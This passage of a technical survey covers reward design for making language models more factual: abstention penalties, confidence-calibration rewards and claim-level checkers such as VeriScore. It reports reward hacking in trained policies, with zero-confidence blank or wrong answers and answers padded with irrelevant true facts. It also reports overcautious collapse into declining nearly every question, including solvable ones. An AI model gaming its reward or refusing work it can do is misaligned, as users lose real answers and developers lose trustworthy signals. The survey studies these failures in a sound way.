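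| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

They conclude that the neutral reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance. That conclusion depends on their truthfulness score, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores higher. Choosing the reward means deciding how bad a false answer is compared with no answer, which an experiment can't settle.

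The results also allow a rough check of the threshold rule. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and false ones by 3.6. About 63% of the answers the model gave up were therefore right, which is within the 50% to 75% range the rule predicts. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only about 13% of the answers given up were right, below the predicted 25% to 50%. The model trained with −0.5 was therefore still guessing on questions where its own reward favoured abstaining. With one run per setting, this isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that training moves a policy towards the threshold without always reaching it.

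### How a strict grader can silence a policy

When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with simple rules, the effect was far more drastic. The policy ended up declining about 96% of the questions and getting the rest wrong. Its hallucination rate was 3.6% and its truthfulness (accuracy minus hallucination) was −3.6, so its accuracy was zero.

A likely cause is that the rules marked many true answers wrong. The policy responds to the share of its answers that the grader accepts (q in the earlier formula), not to the share that are true. Suppose 60% of its answers to a question are true, and the grader rejects 30% of true answers and every false one. Then

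$$q = 0.6 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.42$$

The chance of a positive reward, 0.42, is below the 0.5 needed to answer. Answering earns 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16 on average and abstaining earns 0, so the policy learns to decline a question it usually gets right.

Under a right-or-wrong reward, the same grader would mainly have slowed training. Once abstaining is an option, the level of q itself matters. Writing t for the intended threshold, and fn and fp for the grader's two error rates, answering pays only when

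$$p > \frac{t - fp}{1 - fn - fp}$$

With t = 0.5 and the strict grader above, the real threshold is 0.71. A lenient grader lowers it instead. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a language-model grader for competition mathematics that accepts about a third of wrong answers. That grader would lower a threshold of 0.5 to about 0.33, which would bring back some of the guessing.

High thresholds leave little room for false negatives. The rule-based mathematics checker in the same survey rejects 10.4% of correct answers. With a penalty of 9, the policy needs a 90% chance of being marked right to justify answering. This checker would give even a perfect model only 89.6%, so the model would do best to decline every question.

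A false-negative rate of 30% alone does not explain why TruthRL's accuracy fell to zero, since questions with p above 0.71 would still be worth answering. The grader may have been much stricter than that. GRPO can also make the collapse permanent, because a question stops influencing training once all its sampled answers are abstentions. A policy that only abstains cannot discover the phrasing that the rules accept, as one that still samples answers might.

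### Larger penalties for errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, keep the reward for abstention at 0 and vary the penalty for errors, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first tested whether training was needed. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, school mathematics, medical and science questions, offered "I don't know" as an answer and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for errors. No model abstained on any of the medical questions. But on the hardest set, graduate-level science, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at 100 points.

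In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but they were still overconfident. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, each scored below zero on SimpleQA, so it would have done better by declining every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model for each penalty. The table gives these models' results on hard competition problems from MATH and on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

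| Penalty | Threshold | MATH: correct | MATH: declined | MATH: wrong | MedMCQA: answered | MedMCQA: share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% | not given |

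On MATH, the first point of penalty was by far the best bargain. It removed almost half of the wrong answers and cost less than one point of accuracy. Going from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of wrong answers at a cost of 19 points of correct ones. (The MATH figures may be slightly flattering, because the same questions served to pick the best checkpoint of each run.)

The medical results show how much depends on what the model already knows. It got only half of the questions right, so it answered just one in fourteen at a threshold of 83% and almost none at 91%. No version of this model reached 91% accuracy on the questions it answered, so declining nearly all of them was close to the best strategy under that reward.

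Grading errors had little effect on the threshold in these MATH runs because they affected only about 1% of all responses. The grader required an exact match, and between 10% and 21% of the answers it marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation, such as a different typesetting command for the same fraction.

Developers who want several levels of caution would prefer to train one model rather than one for each level. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model on randomly chosen penalties, with the current penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6, as a policy would if it learned to ignore the penalty in the prompt. Training a model to adjust to a stated penalty therefore seems harder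 than training it for a fixed one.

### Policies that abstain too much, or never start

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fix the penalty at 1 and vary the abstention payment instead, as in TruthRL. By the threshold rule, their payments of −0.95 to 0.3 correspond to penalties of about 0.03 to 1.86 in Reinforced Hesitation, so the two studies cover different parts of one scale. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, with these results:

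| Payment | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than ten points may be due to chance, but Granite's collapse is much larger. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.5% for Qwen. Its average answer therefore scores slightly less than an abstention when the reward for abstaining is 0, and clearly less when it is 0.3. A policy that could tell its good answers from its bad ones would still have answered the questions it knew. Granite apparently learned to always abstain before it learned to make that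 distinction.

On MATH, by contrast, Granite never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Before training, it said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems. With eight samples per problem, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention, and GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the policy never produces.

Jha and colleagues dealt with this by first running supervised fine-tuning on data in which a random 30% of the reference answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for "I don't know", the model got 35% of the MATH problems right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 39%. They present this as a success because the untrained model had been wrong about half the time. But reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning step had reached 66% right and 34% wrong, which gives it 32 points under TruthRL's score,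 compared with 9 for the fine-tuned model. Random labels teach the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it, and the later training evidently didn't fix that.

Choosing the labels by what the model got wrong did worse, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong, though it ought to work better. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too high a share of "I don't know" examples in the data, since about 60% of the model's answers were "I don't know" after the supervised step. They suggest keeping such examples to 20–30% of the data but have not yet tested this.

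### Telling over-abstention from caution

A high abstention rate isn't necessarily a fault. Mohamadi and colleagues checked how often the model trained without a penalty got the questions that each cautious model declined right. On MATH, it solved 33.6% of the problems declined by the penalty-1 model and 75.2% of those declined by the penalty-10 model. With a penalty of 10, the reward favors answering only when the chance of being correct is above 90.9%. Since 75.2% is below that threshold, those abstentions were, on average, correct by the reward's own standard. A developer who finds them excessive can lower the penalty.

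Other cases were real mistakes. The same researchers trained models on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. On one puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right in every attempt, while the penalty-10 model declined 71.9% of the time. In one response, the penalty-10 model followed the same reasoning as the other model but stopped one step before the solution, citing the time spent. In a sample of 44 abstentions from these models, 59% gave similar reasons, such as the problem taking too long. A model can therefore say "I don't know" about a problem it could have solved, and the reward can't detect this.

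Some over-abstention passes with more training. On the easier puzzles, the penalty-10 model's abstention rate jumped to 97% around step 80 but fell back to 10% by step 300. The penalty-20 model never recovered and abstained on every puzzle. Stopping a run at the first sign of collapse could therefore be premature, though the model may not recover with more training.

It probably also helps to teach the task before introducing the penalty. For their mathematics and medical runs, Mohamadi and colleagues first trained briefly with no special reward for abstaining. On the medical questions this raised accuracy from 32.9% to 48.0%, almost entirely because the model learned to finish its answers within the length limit. If the penalty had applied from the start, the model would have looked much less knowledgeable than it was, and abstaining would have been the higher-reward choice on more questions.

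Another approach is to pass the questions that a cautious model declines to less cautious ones. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the penalty-10 model first, then the models with penalties of 5, 2, 1 and 0, and stopped at the first real answer. On MATH this gave 90.0% correct and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. That is barely better than the no-penalty model alone, at 88.5% and 11.4%. Leaving out the no-penalty model gave 88.5% correct, 4.6% declined and 6.9% wrong, nearly the same as the penalty-1 model alone (87.6%, 6.1% and 6.3%). Knowing which model answered does help in judging reliability, since an answer from the first one is right about 96% of the time. But as a way of recovering lost answers on this benchmark, the sequence is little better than a single model trained with a moderate penalty.

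A reward can also be more selective about abstentions. *Abstain-R1* (2026), as Mohamadi and colleagues describe it, rewards a model for declining questions that can't be resolved from the information given and for stating what is missing, which a program can check. A model therefore gets less reward for a blanket "I don't know". This approach suits questions with a missing premise better than plain factual ones, where the only thing missing is the fact itself.

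## Rewards for stated confidence

When a policy abstains, the user learns only that its chance of being right seemed too low. The policy can give more information by attaching a confidence level to its answer, such as "Canberra, 90%". The grader still returns only "correct" or "wrong", but a suitable formula can use that mark to reward the policy for stating the right number. The aim is calibration, which means that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct.

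### Proper scoring rules

Let c be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let I be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule assigns a score to each combination of c and I. The rule is proper if, for any chance p of being correct, stating c = p gives the best average score.

Many sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a model that states confidence c receives a reward of c for a correct answer and −c for a wrong one. If it is right with probability p, its average reward is c(2p − 1), which grows with c whenever p is above 0.5. A model that is right 51% of the time therefore maximizes its average reward by claiming to be certain.

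Two proper rules are common in this research. The Brier score, written as a reward, is −(c − I)². The logarithmic score is ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated with complete certainty would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so developers cap it.

### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the usual point for a correct answer. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), and its reward is I − (c − I)². A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c², so the average is

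$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[r] &= p\,[1-(1-c)^2]-(1-p)\,c^2\\ &= 2pc-c^2\\ &= p^2-(c-p)^2\end{aligned}$$

The last line shows that the best confidence is c = p and that it earns p² on average. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

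Since p² rises with p, the policy also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 40% chance of being correct can earn at most 0.16.

Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, RLCR also gives GRPO a training signal when all the sampled answers to a question are wrong. A wrong answer stated at 20% confidence earns −0.04 and one stated at 90% earns −0.81, so the update favours lower stated confidence.

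### Wrong answers stated with zero confidence

Without the point for correctness, the Brier score of an honest 70% answer averages −0.21. An answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a blank, scores 0, the highest possible score, if the policy gives it zero confidence. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, with averages of −0.61 and 0 for the same two answers. When Damani and colleagues continued training an already accurate model on the Brier score alone, it came to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

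The reward for correctness has to exceed whatever the policy could gain from a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that one point is enough for the Brier score, and that no fixed bonus is enough for an uncapped logarithmic score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate where the incentive reverses in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. With one point for correctness plus the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65. With a doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 0.5.

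They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier or logarithmic score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
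| Correctness + doubled Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

The two faulty combinations did proportionally the most damage on hard questions, where, in theory, the incentive to answer wrongly is strongest. But a policy doesn't always learn to exploit this incentive. The combinations did little damage on one of the mathematics sets, and Damani and colleagues' logarithmic version of RLCR still reached 59.5% on HotpotQA.

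Two earlier methods have no correctness term. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but separates answering from stating confidence. The model first writes its answer, which training then treats as part of the question, so the reward affects only the confidence that follows. The model therefore can't raise its score by answering worse.

*SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward 1 − 2(I − c)², where I is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns the maximum of 1 if the model states zero confidence, while an answer with an honest 70% confidence earns 0.58 on average. A model could therefore gain by answering wrongly on purpose, but this one doesn't seem to have done so. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on three of six test sets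 and lowered it on the other three, with a fall from 37.1% to 35.9% on HotpotQA. The model probably didn't exploit the reward because it was first fine-tuned on correct answers and training was short, at about an hour for both stages.

SaySelf's calibration figures are also hard to compare with the others because Xu and colleagues average the distance between c and I for each answer, which isn't a proper measure. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives an expected error of 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30. The results on questions about a passage that may not contain the answer are more informative. The trained model's average confidence was 74% on the answerable questions and 50% on the unanswerable ones. Asking the untrained model for its confidence gave 76% and 67%.

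### Results of RLCR and Rewarding Doubt

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Each answer depended on two paragraphs, and the researchers kept both for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence.

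They report the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort answers into ten bins by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The last two columns below are averages over six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
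|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point, which is within the margin of error, and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. Outside the training data, its calibration error was still 0.21, though training with the correctness reward had raised the error above the untrained model's. A second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict the first one's mistakes did almost as well as RLCR, but this requires running two models. The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached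 0.09.

Calibration varied widely between question sets, which the averages don't show. RLCR's calibration error was 0.06 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got only 12% right and was still far too confident. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it got 91% right but was much too underconfident, with an error of 0.30. The correctness-trained model had an error of only 0.09 on that set because it states 85–100% confidence on everything and these questions were easy.

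A low calibration error can therefore be an accident, or the result of giving every question the same average confidence. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidences don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, training with RLCR gave an AUROC of 0.69, and training with the correctness reward gave 0.50.

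When Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, RLCR was about as accurate on mathematics as the correctness reward (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, RLCR's calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the correctness reward.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, with confidence stated as a whole number from 0 to 10. Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%, as expected with frozen answers. On medical exam questions, which the training didn't include, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA the error did not improve (0.28 before, 0.29 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Results on TriviaQA also varied by model, and two Qwen models trained the same way still had calibration errors of 0.13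 and 0.15.

Freezing the answer may make calibration slightly worse. Damani and colleagues tried a similar design. They took a model already trained for accuracy and applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. The model kept its accuracy, but its calibration error was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 elsewhere, both slightly worse than RLCR's.

### Confidence within long answers

A biography may contain thirty claims, some well known and some guessed, so one confidence number for the whole text doesn't show which claims are more certain. The logarithmic score can be applied to such a text if the model states its confidence in each sentence and a checker marks each sentence. Tan and colleagues mention this method in their review of earlier work.

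In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used confidence labels in long answers without a confidence reward. They had models reason about a question, then ran VeriScore, an automatic checker that searches the web, on each reasoning step. They labelled each step, for example as "reliable" or "unreliable", by the share of its claims that VeriScore supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. Supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts taught the model to produce the steps, the labels and the cautious answer in one pass. Smaller models had a second stage of training, in which they learned to match a stronger model's word probabilities on their own outputs.

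They tested the models on five sets of long-answer questions using a VeriScore measure that combines factual precision and the number of supported claims. Qwen3 8B rose from 65.6 to 69.1 after fine-tuning and to 70.6 after the second stage. Reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward left it at 65.2, and training it to abstain lowered it to 30.2, because a declined answer contains no supported claims. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to 71.8 with fine-tuning alone, compared with 68.0 for reinforcement learning. The same checker supplied the labels and the test scores, so part of the gain may reflect the checker's biases, though the reinforcement learning runs with VeriScore had the same advantage. The scores measure the finished answers, not whether the labels were calibrated.

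### The chance of being marked right

In all these rewards, I records whether the grader accepts the answer, not whether the answer is true. The average RLCR reward is q² − (c − q)², where q is the chance that the grader accepts the answer, so the best confidence to state is q. If the grader errs at random, q = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp, as before. The language-model mathematics grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepts 84% of true answers and 34% of false ones, so a policy trained perfectly against it would state 84% for an answer it was sure was true and 34% for one it knew was false. Under a right-or-wrong reward, random errors like these mostly slow training, but here they change the confidence that earns the most reward. Tan and colleagues list this effect of grading errors on confidence as a limitation of their work. A developer who knew both error rates could use the formula for q to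 recover p from the stated confidence, but only if the errors were random.

Systematic grading errors distort confidence unevenly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeds 0.5. That rule would accept "University of Massachusetts Boston" for the Amherst campus and reject "UMass Amherst", so a policy would learn high confidence in the wrong answer and low confidence in the right one. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA. In one of their examples, the question is about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The reward would favour low confidence however sure the model was that Sernas was French, because "French" doesn't match the reference.

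Wrong reference answers have the same effect. If 3% of the labels are false and the policy can't predict which, it should learn to state about 97% confidence in answers where it would otherwise state 100%. If the false labels follow a pattern, such as a common misconception, the policy can learn to state that misconception with high confidence. A test with the same grader and the same kind of labels would not reveal these errors, because the stated confidence would match the grades.

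### A number or "I don't know"

Tan and colleagues show that a confidence reward can be understood as an average of abstention rewards. If an answering threshold t were drawn at random after the policy stated its confidence c, the policy would count as abstaining and earn 0 whenever c was below t. Otherwise, a correct answer would earn 1 and a wrong one would lose t/(1 − t), the penalty that gives answering a positive expected reward only when the chance of being correct exceeds t. If t is drawn with density 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, the average is exactly the RLCR reward.

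A model that states its confidence with every answer can serve users with different tolerance for error. A doctor could ignore any answer below 95% confidence, while a quiz player could accept one at 30%. Models trained to abstain have a single threshold built in, and Mohamadi and colleagues had little success in training one model to follow several. A model that always answers also keeps attempting hard questions during training, so it can still learn to solve them. Stated confidence also helps in combining answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote.

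Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a model trained to abstain. Both models had an accuracy of 62.1%, but the model trained to abstain had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. This is weak evidence against abstention, because they told that model never to abstain and then asked it to state its confidence, which it had not learned to do.

The argument for abstention is that readers still see a false answer when it comes with a low confidence score. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the correctness-trained model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25%. The RLCR response is more honest, but a reader who skips the score, or a program that copies only the name, gets a false answer either way. A developer could hide every answer below a confidence cut-off, but how well this works depends on how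 well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, RLCR's AUROC was 0.60, so any cut-off would let through many false answers or hide many of the few correct ones.

Tan and colleagues leave open whether a policy faced with a question it can't answer from the information given should say so with full confidence or guess with near-zero confidence. *CalibraRL* (2026) allows both. It gives answers a correctness reward with a Brier penalty, and gives abstentions a separate reward based on how many of the other answers in the group were right. A wrong answer never receives more than −1, whatever its confidence, so the policy can't make a guess worthwhile by giving it low confidence.

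## Checking long answers against retrieved documents

A stored reference answer works for questions with one short answer, but not for a request such as "Write a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma", which thousands of different texts could satisfy, each with its own mix of true and false statements. For such requests, developers check the text against documents instead. A program splits the policy's text into atomic claims (single checkable statements), searches the documents for evidence on each claim and combines the results into a reward.

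### One paragraph through the checker

Tian and colleagues illustrate the process with a faulty biography of Ma, who is a cellist. In shortened form, the text has Ma born in 1951 in Paris, calls Ma a renowned flutist and mentions a performance at the Sydney Opera House. A language model breaks this into four claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with the name. The program then searches an encyclopedia or the web, and a language model compares each claim with the passages that the search returned. The outcome might look like this:

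| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 | A page gives 1955 | contradicted |
| Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris | A page gives Paris | supported |
| Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist | Every page describes a cellist | contradicted |
| Yo-Yo Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | No page mentions it | inconclusive |

The last step combines the marks into a score, usually factual precision, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Here it is 25%. Ma may well have played in Sydney, but factual precision treats that unsupported claim the same as the false birth year. A reward that penalises only contradictions would not penalise the Sydney claim, or any invented claim that the retrieved pages don't cover.

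### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues introduced this kind of measure with FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the average factual precision of its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer. They scored individual claims because a text, or even a single sentence, can mix supported and unsupported claims, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did in 2023. Human checkers gave ChatGPT a FActScore of 58.3%, and precision was lower for little-known people and towards the end of each answer.

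FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well. Equal weighting causes the most trouble in training, because a policy can earn as much reward for a trivial claim as for an important one. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that estimates a model's FActScore with an error below 2%. That error is for an average over many answers, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A reward depends on the score of each answer, so it can be much noisier.

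Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SAFE, a checker that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was judged correct in 76, so the crowdworkers' labels were a poor standard for measuring its accuracy. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers.

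Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both methods extract every claim in a text, even those that no one could check. From one text about a museum, SAFE extracted "Longwood House is a place" and three more overlapping claims, so a single fact could count several times. Their checker, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events and states that an outside source could confirm. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. VeriScore searches Google for each claim and uses the titles and snippets of up to ten results to mark it as supported or unsupported.

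A model can reach perfect precision with one safe sentence, so SAFE and VeriScore also measure how much an answer contains. Let F be the number of supported claims, T the total number of claims, and K the number that a full answer should contain. Precision is P = F/T, recall is R = min(F/K, 1), and the combined score is

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models it compares, which was 26 for biographies. With that K, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.65, while one with two claims, both supported, scores 0.14. The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary, and the formula penalises short answers even when the user wanted one.

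### From scores to preference pairs

Tian and colleagues turned such scores into a training signal by using FActScore to rank the biographies in their DPO pairs. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a small Llama model judged each one against Wikipedia. They did the same with questions about medical conditions. (A second variant replaced Wikipedia with the model's own confidence.) For Llama 2 7B, the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer were:

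| | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO with FActScore pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

The trained model made fewer errors and also stated more correct facts, so it had not simply learned to write less.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the result, so they also hired people to check answers from a similarly trained Llama 1 model. On biographies, human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about as much as FActScore did. On medical questions, it rose from 66% to 84%, while FActScore rose from 53% to 81%, overstating the gain by about ten points. GPT-4 also judged the trained Llama 1 model's answers less conversational in 77.5% of 40 cases, and some biographies were no longer in chronological order.

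### Running the checker during training

DPO needs each answer checked only once, before training. GRPO produces new answers at every step and can't continue until they have scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Their run at Meta used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so checking the answers one after another would have taken 22 days. They rewrote VeriScore to extract and judge all claims in parallel and to send its searches without waiting for each reply. This reduced the time to under five seconds per answer, though it took 32 high-end graphics processors to run the checking model. (*VeriFastScore* (2025) pursues the same goal by using VeriScore's claims and verdicts to build a faster checker.)

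Their reward for a well-formed answer is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats the starting model's}]$$

An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail, but each additional claim adds less. For the third term, the starting model compares the new answer with one of its own for quality and relevance, and the indicator is 1 if the new answer wins and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, an answer with 24 supported claims out of 30 gets 24/31 + 0.1 = 0.87 if it wins the comparison.

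The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt, and then trained it with GRPO. They tested it on six sets of prompts. LongFact has prompts for several paragraphs on an object or concept, Biography has questions about people, and FAVA and AlpacaFact contain general requests for information. The hard part of FactBench contains prompts from real chats that had drawn many hallucinations. Factory is also a hard set, and people verified its prompts. In the table, detail is the number of supported claims per answer, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

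| Test set | Precision before | Precision after | Detail before | Detail after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 30.7 | 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 30.7 | 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory (hard) | 22.2% | 54.8% | 7.8 | 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench (hard) | 53.3% | 77.1% | 28.3 | 34.3 | 52.8% |
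| Average | 45.0% | 68.1% | 23.5 | 29.0 | 54.4% |

These results come from a model with λ = 0, so it had no separate reward for detail. The increase in detail is probably partly due to the 1 in the denominator. An answer with one correct claim and no others scores 1/2, while an answer with 50 claims, all correct, scores 50/51, so the precision term discourages very short answers.

The evaluation used the original VeriScore, which extracts and judges claims with different models from the fast version, and a stronger judge for the win rate. These differences make it less likely that the policy had only learned to satisfy one particular checker. However, no person checked the answers, and both versions of VeriScore use the same basic method.

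*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports an independent attempt to repeat the result in a 400-step run on a reduced budget. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and detail fell on both. These results give no sign that the method works quickly or with limited resources, though a reduced run doesn't refute the original figures.

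### Short answers and irrelevant facts

Early in their work, the Meta researchers asked a policy who Leon Wildes is. The answer identified him as an immigration attorney, included a statement that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. It scored well on precision and detail but was nearly useless.

The precision term creates this incentive. Suppose an answer makes eight claims about Wildes and six have support. It scores 6/9, or 0.67. If the policy adds 32 true statements about immigration law, 38 of 40 claims have support and the score rises to 38/41, or 0.93. In general, adding a claim raises the expected value of F/(T+1) whenever the claim's chance of support is above the current value. General facts that every model can state correctly nearly always meet this condition.

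The Meta researchers trained the model with different parts of the reward to see what each part did. The figures are averages over the six test sets.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
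| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

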